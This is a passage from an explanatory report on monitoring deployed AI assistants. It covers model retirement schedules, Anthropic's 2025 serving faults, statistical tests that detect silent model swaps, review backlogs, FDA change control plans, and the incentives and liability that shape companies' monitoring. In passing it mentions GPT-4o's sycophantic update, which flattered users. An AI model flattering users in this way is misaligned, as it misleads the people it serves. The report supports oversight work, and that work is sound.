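But pinning only postpones the change. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models, three months for specialised variants and possibly only two weeks for previews. It reserves the right to move faster for safety or legal reasons. In mid-November 2026, its page listed 34 entries due to shut down between 1 December and the following 1 April. Customers' fine-tuned versions shut down with the model they came from.

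The recommended replacement can also change while a customer is testing it. In June, OpenAI gave customers six months to move off GPT-5. A list quoted in *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, gave GPT-5.5 as the replacement. By mid-November OpenAI recommended GPT-6.1 Sol, and by early December it recommended GPT-6.2 Sol, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). A vendor that had spent the summer testing GPT-5.5 could still use it, because that model had no shutdown date in the API. But in June, OpenAI's *Deprecations* also directed users of an older image model to GPT Image 2, and in November the company announced that GPT Image 2 would shut down in February 2027.

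Companies differ in how they handle requests to a model after its last day. A request to a retired OpenAI model returns an error. Google planned to redirect requests for two Gemini 2.5 models to newer models from 1 December 2026, so customers' software would keep working but the answers would change. The error is inconvenient, but it is better for monitoring because the customer can't miss it. The developer who started the forum thread wasn't sure which of these to expect, and asked whether the general name would still work after its dated snapshot was retired and, if so, which model it would point to.

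The bank also needs to pin its measuring instruments. If the LLM judge runs on a model that closes in December, the bank must calibrate the new judge against human graders before it can compare January with November. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation tool, Evals, to close on 30 November 2026 and advised customers to move to another product. Automatic jobs are also easy to forget. When OpenAI gave a month's notice that it would remove GPT-5.4 from its coding tool Codex for users signed in through ChatGPT, *Белешке о издању* (2026), the Serbian edition of its release notes, told customers to update their saved settings, custom agents and scheduled tasks.

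A vendor that runs an open-weight model on its own machines never has to retire it, but must maintain the serving software. Changes to that software can alter the model's answers even when the model file stays the same.

### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

Pinning a model version would have given little protection against the faults that Anthropic described in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025). The faults were in the infrastructure that ran its Claude models, so a customer could have asked for the same version as before and got worse answers.

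| Fault | Began | What went wrong | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | 5 August | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts | Fix released from 4 September, complete on Anthropic's own platform by 16 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Misconfigured servers sometimes gave a high probability to very unlikely words, so that Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer | 2 September |
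| Faulty word selection | 25 August | New code exposed a hidden bug in a compiler, and the software sometimes chose from the wrong candidate words | 4 September for Claude Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Claude Opus 3 |

The misrouting at first affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. The system also tended to send a user's later requests to the same kind of server, so the fault affected some people repeatedly while others may have noticed nothing.

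Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August. The first fix for the misrouting came 30 days after the fault began. The fix for the corrupted output came after eight days, perhaps because Chinese characters in an English answer are easy to notice.

Anthropic checked its models with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics, and it released changes to small groups first. The company admits that its evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A model can write one strange word and still pass a test by getting the final answer right. The three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. Anthropic's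 privacy rules also limited when engineers could read conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

A small fault of this kind is hard to detect from outside. Suppose 0.8% of the bank's conversations go to the wrong server, and the share of bad answers in them doubles from 4% to 8%. The overall rate rises from 4% to 4.032%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, the bank would need to grade about 4.7 million conversations from before the fault began and as many from after, but it has only one million a month. If 16% of conversations went to the wrong server, as happened at Anthropic only in the worst hour, about 12,500 from each period would be enough.

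A record of which server answered would make the task far easier. The bank could then compare the misrouted conversations directly with the rest, and about 430 from each group would be enough to tell 8% from 4%. But somebody would still have to think of comparing the servers. When complaints rose on 29 August, Anthropic had all the relevant records but didn't immediately connect the rise with that day's routine change.

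Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous quality checks on the systems that serve real users, and better tools for investigating complaints while preserving privacy. The continuous checks seem the most useful, since testing a correctly configured server can't reveal a fault on another one. The account is Anthropic's own, and outsiders can't verify the percentages, but it is unusually detailed, and Anthropic had little reason to invent failures that make it look less competent.

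### Testing for a silent change

Customers can send the same questions to a model before and after a suspected change and compare the answers, without waiting for a postmortem. They have to allow for some variation, because a language model's answers can differ even when the model hasn't changed.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) turned this into a statistical test in *Model Equality Testing*. The bank could apply it as follows.

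1. Choose, say, 25 questions and collect ten answers to each while the assistant is working well.
2. Later, collect another ten answers to each question, with the same settings.
3. Score the similarity of every pair of answers to the same question. A simple score counts the positions at which the two texts match.
4. Calculate the average similarity among old answers, plus the average among new answers, minus twice the average between old and new. If nothing has changed, the result should be close to zero.
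5. Shuffle the labels "old" and "new" many times and recalculate. If almost no shuffle gives a result as large as the real one, the model has probably changed.

Suppose the similarity is 0.60 among the old answers, 0.60 among the new ones, and 0.52 between old and new answers. The result is 0.60 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.52, or 0.16. If only three of 1,000 shuffles reach 0.16, the difference between the two groups is unlikely to be due to chance.

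Gao and colleagues tried such tests on models they had altered, for example by quantization or fine-tuning. With an average of ten samples per question, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it detected a typical alteration about three times in four. They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had released.

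These results are now out of date for the individual services, but the method doesn't depend on them. It does need a reference for comparison, which anyone can produce for an open-weight model by running the original file. For a closed model, the bank has only its own earlier samples, so it can detect a change since then but can't tell whether it was getting the right model in the first place. The test also doesn't show whether the new answers are worse, since an update that made them friendlier would trigger it too.

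Newer work has made testing cheaper. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) request a single word of output and record the probabilities the model gave to the possible words. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the method compares averages. It detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. A customer could afford to run it every hour, with some correction for repeated tests. However, many services don't reveal the probabilities it needs.

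In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined the harder case of a dishonest provider. They found that tests based on text alone work poorly when a provider substitutes a quantized copy of the model or uses a cheaper model for only some requests. They also considered hardware that can prove which model it is running, but this would require the provider's cooperation.

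Anthropic's misrouting was accidental, but to a tester it would have looked like the second of those cases. While the fault affected 0.8% of traffic, about two of 250 test requests would have reached the wrong servers. Because of how the system assigned users to servers, a tester might instead have found that all the requests were affected, or none. Tests for silent changes work best when the change affects every user, such as the host's switch to a quantized copy of the bank's model.

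### When output grows faster than review

Growth in volume reduces the share of conversations that reviewers can read, even if the assistant stays the same. Suppose the bank's staff can read 10,000 conversations a month, and 4% of all conversations contain a bad answer.

| | One million conversations | Three million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Bad conversations | 40,000 | 120,000 |
| Found in a random sample of 10,000 | About 400 | About 400 |
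| Share of all bad conversations found | 1% | 0.3% |
| Margin of error for the overall rate | ±0.4 percentage points | ±0.4 percentage points |

A random sample of fixed size measures the error rate equally well as use grows, because its precision depends almost entirely on the number of conversations read. Growth is therefore a weak excuse for not knowing how often the assistant is wrong. But sampling helps few of the customers affected by errors, and the share it helps shrinks as use grows.

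Triage sends reviewers to the conversations most likely to need them. The monitor for serious errors in the earlier example produced about 10,000 alerts from a million conversations, of which 95 were real. From three million conversations, it would produce about 30,000 alerts, of which 285 would be real. If staff could still read only 10,000 alerts and chose them at random, they would find about 94 serious errors and leave 191 unreviewed. They could do better by starting with the conversations that involve the most money, though they would still need to sample some unflagged ones.

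Software has a similar problem. In July 2026, He and colleagues reported that code was being produced faster than people could review it. Sampling works less well for code than for conversations. A bad answer usually affects one customer, but an unread change to the assistant's code can affect all of them, so the vendor can't simply read one change in 100.

A backlog builds up even when changes arrive only slightly faster than reviewers can check them. If the vendor's programmers and their AI tools produce 60 changes a day and reviewers can properly check 50, 300 changes will be waiting after 30 working days, which is six days' work. The vendor can slow down, hire more reviewers or let changes through with less scrutiny. The last option is tempting because it removes the backlog from the figures, but a record that someone approved a change doesn't show that they understood it.

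It makes sense to review code changes more closely when mistakes would have more serious consequences. A change to the wording of a greeting can go through after automatic tests, while two people should read a change to the software that looks up balances. But it is hard to decide in advance which changes are minor. The rise in misrouting at Anthropic came from a change the company considered routine.

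Only automated review can grow as fast as the output it checks. A language model can read all three million conversations, or every change to the code, without fatigue. But people still have to check the LLM judge, and they must check it again with each new version of the assistant or the judge. It seems reasonable to let automated review pass low-risk work and reject obvious failures, and to require human approval for changes that could harm many customers before anyone noticed.

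### Approving changes in advance

US medical regulators have a procedure for software that its maker expects to keep changing. Normally, a significant change to a medical device may need a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since December 2022, the law has allowed manufacturers to ask the agency to approve certain future changes together with the device, in a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's guidance on such plans for AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (final version, December 2024), calls for a plan to have three parts.

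1. A description of the planned modifications, which should be specific and limited in number.
2. A protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the way the update reaches users.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the modifications, and of how the manufacturer will control the risks.

For example, the maker of software that looks for lung nodules on scans might plan to retrain it on images from additional types of scanner. The plan could require the new version to find at least 90% of nodules on a fixed test set, with no more false alarms than before and no worse results for women than for men. If the new version passes, the maker can release it without another application. If it fails, or if the maker wants the software to look for broken ribs as well, the plan doesn't cover the change.

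This lets the manufacturer release updates faster, but it must commit to a pass mark before seeing the results. If an otherwise attractive version scores 89%, the manufacturer can't lower the pass mark to approve it. This is an advantage over ordinary monitoring, in which people often decide how much deterioration is acceptable when they already have a reason to want the update.

The procedure fits general-purpose models poorly. Modifications must normally stay within a stated intended use, but a general-purpose model has thousands of uses that its developer doesn't know about. The developer also couldn't list the modifications in any useful detail, because the same training may make a new model better at answering fee questions, more likely to flatter customers and worse at reading tables. A plan could set pass marks only for effects that somebody had predicted, so a plan that tested accuracy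 would probably have missed GPT-4o's sycophancy.

It suits the bank's assistant much better because the assistant has a defined job. The bank and vendor could agree that the vendor may adopt a new model if it gets at least 96% of a fixed set of fee questions right, does no worse in Spanish, and produces no serious errors on a list of past incidents. Anything that adds a new function, such as disputing card payments, would need separate approval. The plan should also say who can order a return to the old version, and until when. Under OpenAI's policy, the vendor might have six months to complete the move, and the old version is usually unavailable after the shutdown date.

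Such a plan works only for changes its owner knows about. The vendor doesn't decide when a host alters its serving software, so the plan would need regular tests for unannounced changes as well as a test before each planned one. A medical manufacturer that builds its device on another company's model has the same problem. Even if it promises the FDA how it will respond to a new version, it can't guarantee that the current one will still be available in two years.

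### Whether standards must always lag

A common objection to any standard for monitoring is that it would be out of date by the time it was published. The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, and its duties for most high-risk systems will apply only from December 2027. GPT-5.5 was available in ChatGPT for less than six months. The argument is that if a standard takes three years to write and a model lasts half a year, the standard will always describe models that have already been replaced.

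The argument is right about some kinds of content. A standard would become outdated if it named approved models or specified a benchmark on which every new model scored 99%. The same would happen if it required a particular product, as OpenAI's closure of Evals shows.

But much of what a bank needs doesn't change with each release. Whatever the model, it should record which version gave each answer, keep a fixed set of questions, compare old and new models before switching, and recalibrate its judge afterwards. The general test for comparing two samples that Gao and colleagues adapted is years older than today's chatbots. A standard could require notice of changes and leave the length of the notice period to an annex that a committee revises every year. Similarly, under the FDA's plans, the regulator fixes the form of the commitment and the manufacturer supplies the tests.

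Procedures can go out of date too, though more slowly. A procedure written for chatbots in 2023 might have required a company to keep every question and answer, but that record would miss most of what an agent does when it files a claim or asks a shop for a refund. The words "always" and "must" are therefore too strong, since parts of any standard will become outdated when new kinds of system appear, but not necessarily with each new version of an existing kind.

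## Incentives to monitor and to disclose

Incentives are misaligned when the party that can monitor an AI system would pay for the monitoring but others would get much of the benefit. For this reason, a bank could know exactly how to test each new version of its AI assistant and still decide not to.

### The bank's sum

Suppose monitoring the assistant properly would cost the bank $30,000 a month, mostly for staff and computing. It would save the bank $20,000 a month in losses such as refunds and time spent on complaints. It would also prevent $50,000 a month in losses to others, mainly customers who get bad advice from the assistant at this bank or at others that use it. The bank decides not to monitor properly because it would lose $10,000 a month by doing so, even though the monitoring would prevent $70,000 a month in total losses.

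**bank's net gain = its own losses prevented + (share of others' losses it must bear × others' losses prevented) − cost of monitoring − added legal cost**

| Situation | Calculation | Net gain per month | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank bears only its own losses | $20,000 − $30,000 | −$10,000 | Declines |
| It must also bear a quarter of others' losses | $20,000 + $12,500 − $30,000 | +$2,500 | Monitors |
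| In addition, what it finds adds $10,000 in expected legal cost | $20,000 + $12,500 − $30,000 − $10,000 | −$7,500 | Declines |

The bank breaks even on monitoring if it bears 20% of others' losses, or 40% with the added legal cost. That cost of $10,000 a month might come from a 1% monthly chance of finding something that leads to a $1 million lawsuit. It includes only the legal cost that monitoring adds, so it would be zero if customers could win the same lawsuit whether or not the bank had looked for the fault.

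A real bank would need monitoring to estimate most of these numbers. A bank that has never checked its assistant's answers can judge its losses only from complaints, so it will probably underestimate them. Some errors make the bank money. For example, correcting the advice to bereaved customers about a parent's overdraft would reduce its income.

Banks that share a vendor also have a reason to wait for one another. If one bank finds a fault and the vendor fixes it for everyone, the other banks benefit without paying. The vendor could do the shared part of the work and charge them all. But a participant in NIST's workshops said that suppliers need their customers' support to build monitoring features, and that customers otherwise have no incentive to pay for them.

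### Pressure to release quickly

Competition can add to the cost of monitoring, because a vendor that delays its launch to monitor a system may lose business to a faster rival. Suppose two vendors are competing for a $400,000 contract, and each could first run a closely monitored pilot for a month. If both run the pilot, or neither does, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one does, its rival launches first and wins 75% of the time. Whatever the other vendor does, skipping the pilot raises a vendor's chance of winning by 25 percentage points, which is worth $100,000. Both therefore skip it, and each has the same 50% chance as if both had run it. A rule requiring both to run the pilot would not put either at a disadvantage.

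The evidence that competition weakens monitoring consists mostly of opinions. Rao and colleagues report that workshop participants described a "move fast and break things" mindset even in fields where mistakes have serious consequences. They also cite Pratt and Tanjaya, who identify "race to the bottom" behaviour in the competition for market share and users' attention. Stein and Dunlop wrote in 2024 that companies using AI save money and sometimes outcompete others, but with lower safety standards. None of these sources compares monitoring at companies that face more competition with monitoring at those that face less, so it is hard to tell how large the effect is.

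The best objection to the claim that monitoring delays releases is that it happens afterward and needn't hold them up. Good monitoring might even let a company release sooner, because the company could notice a fault and return to the old version within hours. Software companies have built automatic checks into their releases for many years, and the checks did not make them slow.

This is a good answer for faults that show up quickly, such as a wrong overdraft fee. It is less convincing for an unsuitable loan, because the bank may learn about the mistake only after thousands of customers have borrowed. Speed also affects how a company uses its staff, since an engineer who spends a month building a monitor can't spend that time on a feature that a competitor has just announced.

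### When knowledge creates a duty

Monitoring produces records that a court may later treat as proof that the company knew about a danger. The company could respond to this risk by acting on what it finds or by monitoring less closely.

A Canadian case shows how important such records can become. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar. Employees reviewed and banned the account, but the company didn't tell the police. On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI confirmed the flag, review and ban in a letter to the Canadian government (CP24, 2026). It said it had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral. It also disclosed that she had evaded the ban with a second account, which it discovered only after police named her.

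Bloomberg's *OpenAI flagged Canada suspect 8 months before mass shooting* relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on anonymous sources, that about a dozen employees debated the case and some urged leaders to alert the police.

The case is not good evidence that fear of liability kept OpenAI silent. In CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), the company gives other reasons for its high threshold for police referrals: an unannounced police visit can distress the account holder, and referrals raise privacy concerns. Both reasons are reasonable. A company that faced liability only for staying silent might report large numbers of harmless users to protect itself, which would burden both the users and the police.

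The case shows that a company's monitoring can create records that are later used as evidence against it. By November 2026, OpenAI faced 41 lawsuits from victims' relatives, survivors, the province and the school district. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that OpenAI should have alerted the authorities when its safety system flagged the account. They also allege that two employees who reviewed the account found a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. Capriel (2026), in *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*, reports that the province considers the chat logs and OpenAI's internal review records the most important evidence.

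OpenAI denies that it had a duty to warn the police. Its lawyers argue that the US Constitution's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots, and that neither OpenAI nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. They add that none of the more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school.

In *Tarasoff* (1976), the California Supreme Court considered the case of a patient who told his therapist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. Nobody warned her, and he killed her. The court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a potential victim once they determine, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. In *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, Lior (2026) supports a similar but narrow duty for AI companies. She warns that a broad duty might lead companies to avoid monitoring so that they could claim they didn't know about a danger.

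Lior also gives the best objection to this worry, that courts would probably reject wilful blindness when there is clear evidence that serious harm can occur. Therapists already can't escape the duty by failing to notice an obvious danger, because the rule includes the words "or should determine". If a court treated the bank the same way, the bank would be liable for errors it should have found, and most of the $10,000 penalty for looking would disappear.

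The duty proposed in *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings* (Lior, 2026) would apply only after an AI system has flagged a user and people have reviewed the case. This would limit false alarms, but because the company decides how many flags its employees review, it could avoid the duty by banning accounts automatically and employing fewer reviewers. Lior also discusses a lawsuit against Google over the suicide of Jonathan Gavalas. According to the complaint, Google's systems flagged his account 38 times in five weeks, but the company never restricted it. If no employee reviewed those flags, the proposed duty would not have applied. Lawmakers could close this gap by also requiring companies to review the most serious flags.

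There is no public sign that OpenAI has reduced its monitoring because of the lawsuits, and the prediction that liability will make companies monitor less remains unconfirmed. OpenAI promised to improve its detection systems, and it said that under its new rules it would refer the account it banned in June 2025 to the police. Monitoring less wouldn't remove all of its legal risk, because the lawsuits also concern what ChatGPT told the attacker. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* quotes the judge describing the chatbot's responses as "a central issue".

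Legal risk may have a stronger effect on what companies disclose. In February, British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI for information about its policies and the attacker's interactions with its applications. The commissioner's office says the company did not comply. The office issued an order in September, which OpenAI asked a court to review, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). In the US lawsuits, OpenAI asked the court to keep the full account history sealed, arguing that its release could affect the police investigation. The judge rejected most of the redactions OpenAI wanted and ordered the logs unsealed on 8 December.

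OpenAI may have had good reasons to resist, since the logs contain sensitive material. Still, other companies will notice how much of a safety team's work can become public. A bank's lawyers might respond by asking employees to discuss serious errors by phone instead of writing them down. The bank would still monitor its AI assistant, but the next employee to investigate the same error would have no written record.

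### Disclosure that helps rivals

A company that monitors its product may still withhold the findings because they reveal how the product works or make it look bad. In Rao and colleagues' report, workshop participants said that much relevant information is proprietary, and that some parties have reasons to hide facts that would help society but reflect badly on themselves. The report also cites Bommasani and colleagues, who say that concerns about trade secrets and legal exposure work against transparency.

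Stein and Dunlop found in 2024 that competition and privacy concerns made hosts reluctant to disclose who used their models. They added that AI companies had declined to commit to voluntarily sharing information with public bodies.

Suppose the bank's vendor measures its assistant carefully and publishes an error rate of 4%. A rival's assistant gets 6% of answers wrong, but the rival has never measured its error rate and publishes nothing. The rival's sales staff can quote the 4% to every bank they visit, and the better vendor loses sales because it disclosed its error rate. If both had to publish a figure calculated the same way, the better vendor would gain from disclosure.

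However, much of the information that others need has little value to a rival. The vendor could warn every bank that the assistant gives wrong advice about a dead parent's overdraft without revealing how it built the product. It could also give error rates to a regulator in confidence. IBM scored highest on the Foundation Model Transparency Index and continues to sell AI to businesses, so a company can disclose extensively and still compete. But IBM's business customers may value transparency more than the public does, so a developer of a consumer chatbot might gain less from doing the same.

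### Slow internal approval

An organisation may want to monitor its AI systems and still make it difficult for its own staff to do so. Rao and colleagues quote a workshop participant who found compliance "incredibly burdensome". The participant's organisation could take months to approve a field study, even one exempt from the full ethics review for research on people, and could also take months to hire someone directly.

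Such delays matter more when models change quickly. In the earlier example of GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT, the bank had only 84 days in which comparing letters was still useful. A 90-day wait for approval, starting on the day of the release, would outlast that period.

An employee can also avoid the wait for approval by not proposing a study. Nobody will blame her for a study that never happened, but she may get the blame if an approved one upsets customers. The organisation's records will then show few refused studies, although the approval process has discouraged many.

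The main objection to weakening approval procedures is that they protect people. A study of bereaved customers would involve reading private conversations and perhaps phoning people soon after a death. The bank should have someone other than the researcher consider whether that is acceptable. It could save time and keep this protection by approving a standard study design in advance, with limits on what employees may read and whom they may contact. Only studies that went beyond those limits would need a new review.

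The evidence for this obstacle is thin because it comes mainly from one participant. The report doesn't give the participant's employer, which matters because federal agencies and universities may have slower procedures than a software vendor.

### Rewarding the wrong measure

Stronger incentives don't help if they reward the wrong thing. Participants in NIST's workshops named two problems of this kind, Goodhart's law and the streetlight effect.

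According to **Goodhart's law**, a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control behaviour. Suppose the bank notices that customers usually phone its staff when the assistant hasn't solved their problem. It offers the vendor a bonus if the share of chats followed by a phone call falls. The vendor hides the phone number behind three extra questions, and the share drops from 12% to 7%. The assistant solves no more problems than before, but some customers have given up on calling. Phone calls are no longer a good sign of unsolved problems because the vendor now has a reason to prevent them.

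The bank could protect itself by having its own employees grade a random sample of conversations and not basing the vendor's bonus on those grades. If calls fell while the grades stayed the same, the bank would have reason to suspect that the bonus had caused the drop.

The **streetlight effect** is the habit of searching where information is easy to get instead of where the answer is likely to be. The name comes from a joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. The bank monitors answers about fees rather than conversations about loans because software can compare every answer about fees with the fee schedule at almost no cost. To judge a conversation about a loan, a trained employee has to read it and perhaps wait months to see whether the customer can repay.

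Suppose 1% of 300,000 fee conversations go wrong and cost customers $5 each, while 1% of 2,000 loan conversations go wrong and cost $2,000 each. The fee errors cost $15,000 and the loan errors $40,000, but the bank's dashboard shows only the fee errors. The bank would do better to start by listing the most expensive mistakes and then work out what data would reveal each one.

### Whether companies can check themselves

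A workshop participant asked how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring given so many compliance failures. That probably depends on who loses from the fault. If a bank finds that its AI assistant is making errors that cost the bank refunds, it has a strong reason to fix them. But if the assistant steers customers towards expensive loans, the bank profits, and its monitoring team may struggle to get anyone's attention.

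New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to get a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor, publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool. The law covers tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and each employer initially decides whether its own tool qualifies. An employer that decides the law doesn't apply publishes nothing, so outsiders can't distinguish it from one that doesn't use such a tool.

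In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City enforced its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews. The Comptroller explained in a newsletter, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), that the city had trouble spotting violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post a bias audit. Job applicants often didn't know that a tool had screened them, so they had no reason to complain.

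RiskTemplate's compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance that the city had missed, while the city had found one. This suggests that the city was missing most violations. It doesn't show that more than half of the companies broke the law, because the 17 are only potential violations and one company may account for several.

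If the city catches about one violation in 18, a $10,000 fine has an expected cost of less than $600. An employer that complies pays for the audit and risks a lawsuit if the published summary suggests discrimination. For an employer that considers only money, ignoring the law could easily be cheaper than following it.

This is evidence against relying on companies to report themselves when nobody checks. It doesn't show that the companies' internal monitoring is inaccurate, because the state auditors examined the city's enforcement, not the quality of the bias audits.

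Public bodies have a similar problem when they report on themselves. A later state audit examined the city's reliance on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use (City & State, 2026). A city spokesperson responded that the latest annual report documented a record number of tools. Agencies may have become better at reporting, or they may be using more AI, but the total doesn't show how many tools are missing from the list. The city could estimate that number by comparing the reports of a few randomly chosen agencies with their purchase records.

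### Whether reputation is enough

Some people would argue that companies already have enough reason to monitor because customers leave when a product fails. In the bank's calculation, monitoring would break even without any law if it saved an extra $10,000 a month in business.

OpenAI's withdrawal of the sycophantic GPT-4o update is good evidence for this view, because the company acted on users' complaints without an order from a regulator. Within 16 days of the Tumbler Ridge attack, OpenAI announced stricter rules for referring users to the police. It was under heavy political pressure, but no new law yet required the rules.

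Reputation works as an incentive when people notice the harm, know which company caused it and can go elsewhere. GPT-4o's flattery met these conditions unusually well. Dai and colleagues point out that it seemed to affect all kinds of users, whereas some failures affect only a few people. The bereaved customers don't know that the bank has harmed them, so they have no reason to leave.

Reputational damage can also fall on the wrong company. If one bank finds the overdraft error and announces it, newspapers will write about that bank. Another bank whose assistant makes the same error will keep its good name as long as it doesn't look. This damage enters the calculation in the same way as the added legal cost.

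In the Tumbler Ridge case, the reaction came only after people had died. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, told reporters the new rules were "cold comfort" for the families. He argued that AI companies can't be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds and called for a national minimum. Concern for reputation may therefore be enough for common, visible faults, but it gives the bank little reason to search for rare or hidden ones.

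### How remedies change the bank's sum

Governments, customers and insurers can each change this calculation in a different way. Without any remedy, the bank in the table loses $10,000 a month if it monitors. The terms are invented, and each remedy is applied on its own unless noted.

| Remedy | Terms | Bank's net gain from monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| None | | −$10,000 |
| Liability for harm | The bank pays a quarter of others' losses, whatever it knew | +$2,500 |
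| Liability that grows with knowledge | The same, but what the bank finds adds $10,000 in legal cost | −$7,500 |
| The same liability with a safe harbour | No added legal cost for faults that the bank reports and repairs | +$2,500 |
| Procurement terms | The vendor must pay $12,000 of the monthly cost | +$2,000 |
| Insurance | The premium is $12,000 a month lower if the bank monitors | +$2,000 |
| Mandatory audits | A 10% chance each month of a $200,000 penalty for not monitoring | +$10,000 |
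| Voluntary accord | No penalty | −$10,000 |

**Liability** works only to the extent that victims can use it. If half of the customers never discover their losses, the bank effectively bears an eighth of others' losses instead of a quarter. Its net gain from monitoring falls to −$3,750, so it doesn't monitor. Victims also need evidence, which is often in the company's records. In an article on liability for foundation models, Ramakrishnan proposes a "malfunction doctrine" that would help. If a model clearly failed to perform as safely as people could legitimately expect, or behaved much like a person committing a crime or an intentional wrong, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the company was careless. Companies would then gain less from not knowing about a fault. Ramakrishnan also acknowledges that liability law has limits as a way of governing AI.

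**A safe harbour** is a promise of legal protection for companies that meet certain conditions, much as US pilots can avoid a penalty by reporting an honest mistake. It removes a deterrent to monitoring but adds no incentive, so a bank that bears none of the others' losses still won't monitor. The protection must also be narrow. If it blocked customers' claims for the harm itself, it would remove the $12,500 that made monitoring worthwhile for the bank. A sensible version would protect the bank from extra penalties for having known about the error, as long as it repaid the customers.

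**Procurement terms** are conditions a buyer puts in a contract, so the bank could use them without a new law. The vendor will probably try to recover the $12,000 by raising its price. The arrangement still saves money if the vendor can monitor more cheaply than the bank, for example by building one tool for ten banks. Large banks and governments can insist on such terms, but a small bank may have to accept the vendor's standard contract.

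**Insurance** can weaken or strengthen the incentive to monitor. If an insurer covers the bank's $20,000 in losses and charges the same premium whether or not the bank monitors, the bank saves nothing by preventing them. Its net gain from monitoring falls from −$10,000 to −$30,000. A discount for monitoring corrects this, but the insurer has to know how much monitoring reduces losses, and it can't get that figure from the public incident databases.

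**Mandatory audits**, the approach of Illinois's SB 315, make it costly not to monitor. With a $200,000 penalty, the bank must expect at least a 5% chance each month of being caught for monitoring to be worthwhile financially. New York's experience suggests that legally requiring audits doesn't guarantee that chance. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays may also be reluctant to report bad news. An audit can also confirm that the bank has a monitoring programme without testing whether it finds errors. A better audit would include a few conversations with known mistakes and check whether the bank's monitor flagged them.

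**Voluntary accords** do not change companies' legal incentives to monitor and disclose. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). No court can enforce it, so a company that breaks it mainly risks its reputation and its relations with the government.

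Such an accord could still ease the pressure to release quickly, because a company loses less by being careful if its rivals have promised to be careful too. But in the example of the two vendors, each would still gain $100,000 by quietly skipping the pilot. The promise would change their behaviour only if each could see whether the other was keeping it, so the external auditor's findings would have to reach the other signatories or the public.

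## What monitoring costs and who can do it

The bank's calculation used a single figure for the cost of monitoring, $30,000 a month. But the cost has several parts, and growth in use or a new model affects each differently. Participants in NIST's workshops mentioned the "significant costs of comprehensive monitoring", but Rao and colleagues report no amounts, so the figures below are invented. They assume that staff cost $60 an hour and take three minutes to read a conversation.

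| Part | What the bank pays for | Cost per month | Grows with use? | Recurs with each model version? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Choosing measures, connecting logs, setting alert thresholds ($60,000 spread over two years) | $2,500 | No | Partly, because thresholds may need resetting |
| Storage | Conversations and records of the documents and model version behind each answer | $200 | Yes | No |
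| Computing | Software that reads every conversation | $2,000 | Yes | Briefly, while two versions run side by side |
| Labelling | Grading 2,000 random conversations a month, plus 6,200 test answers for each of two new versions a year | $9,100 | Hardly | Yes |
| Alert review | Reading about 10,100 flagged conversations | $30,300 | Yes | It can jump if the monitor makes more mistakes on the new model's answers |
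| Investigation | Finding the causes of three faults, at 40 hours each | $7,200 | Only if there are more faults | Often |
| Repair | Fixing and retesting them, at 20 hours each | $3,600 | Only if there are more faults | Often |
| **Total** | | **$54,900** | | |

The original $30,000 would pay for little more than the alert review. Most of the money goes on people. This fits Naveed and colleagues' finding that tools have largely automated detecting problems, while configuring monitors, investigating problems and responding to them still take substantial human work.

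If the assistant grew to three million conversations a month, the total cost would rise to about $120,000, but the cost per conversation would fall from 5.5 cents to 4 cents. A small bank with 20,000 conversations a month would save nearly all the costs of computing and alert review, but it would need the same set-up and about as many labels, and it might have the same three faults. Its total cost would be about $23,000, or $1.15 per conversation.

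### The bank's alert review

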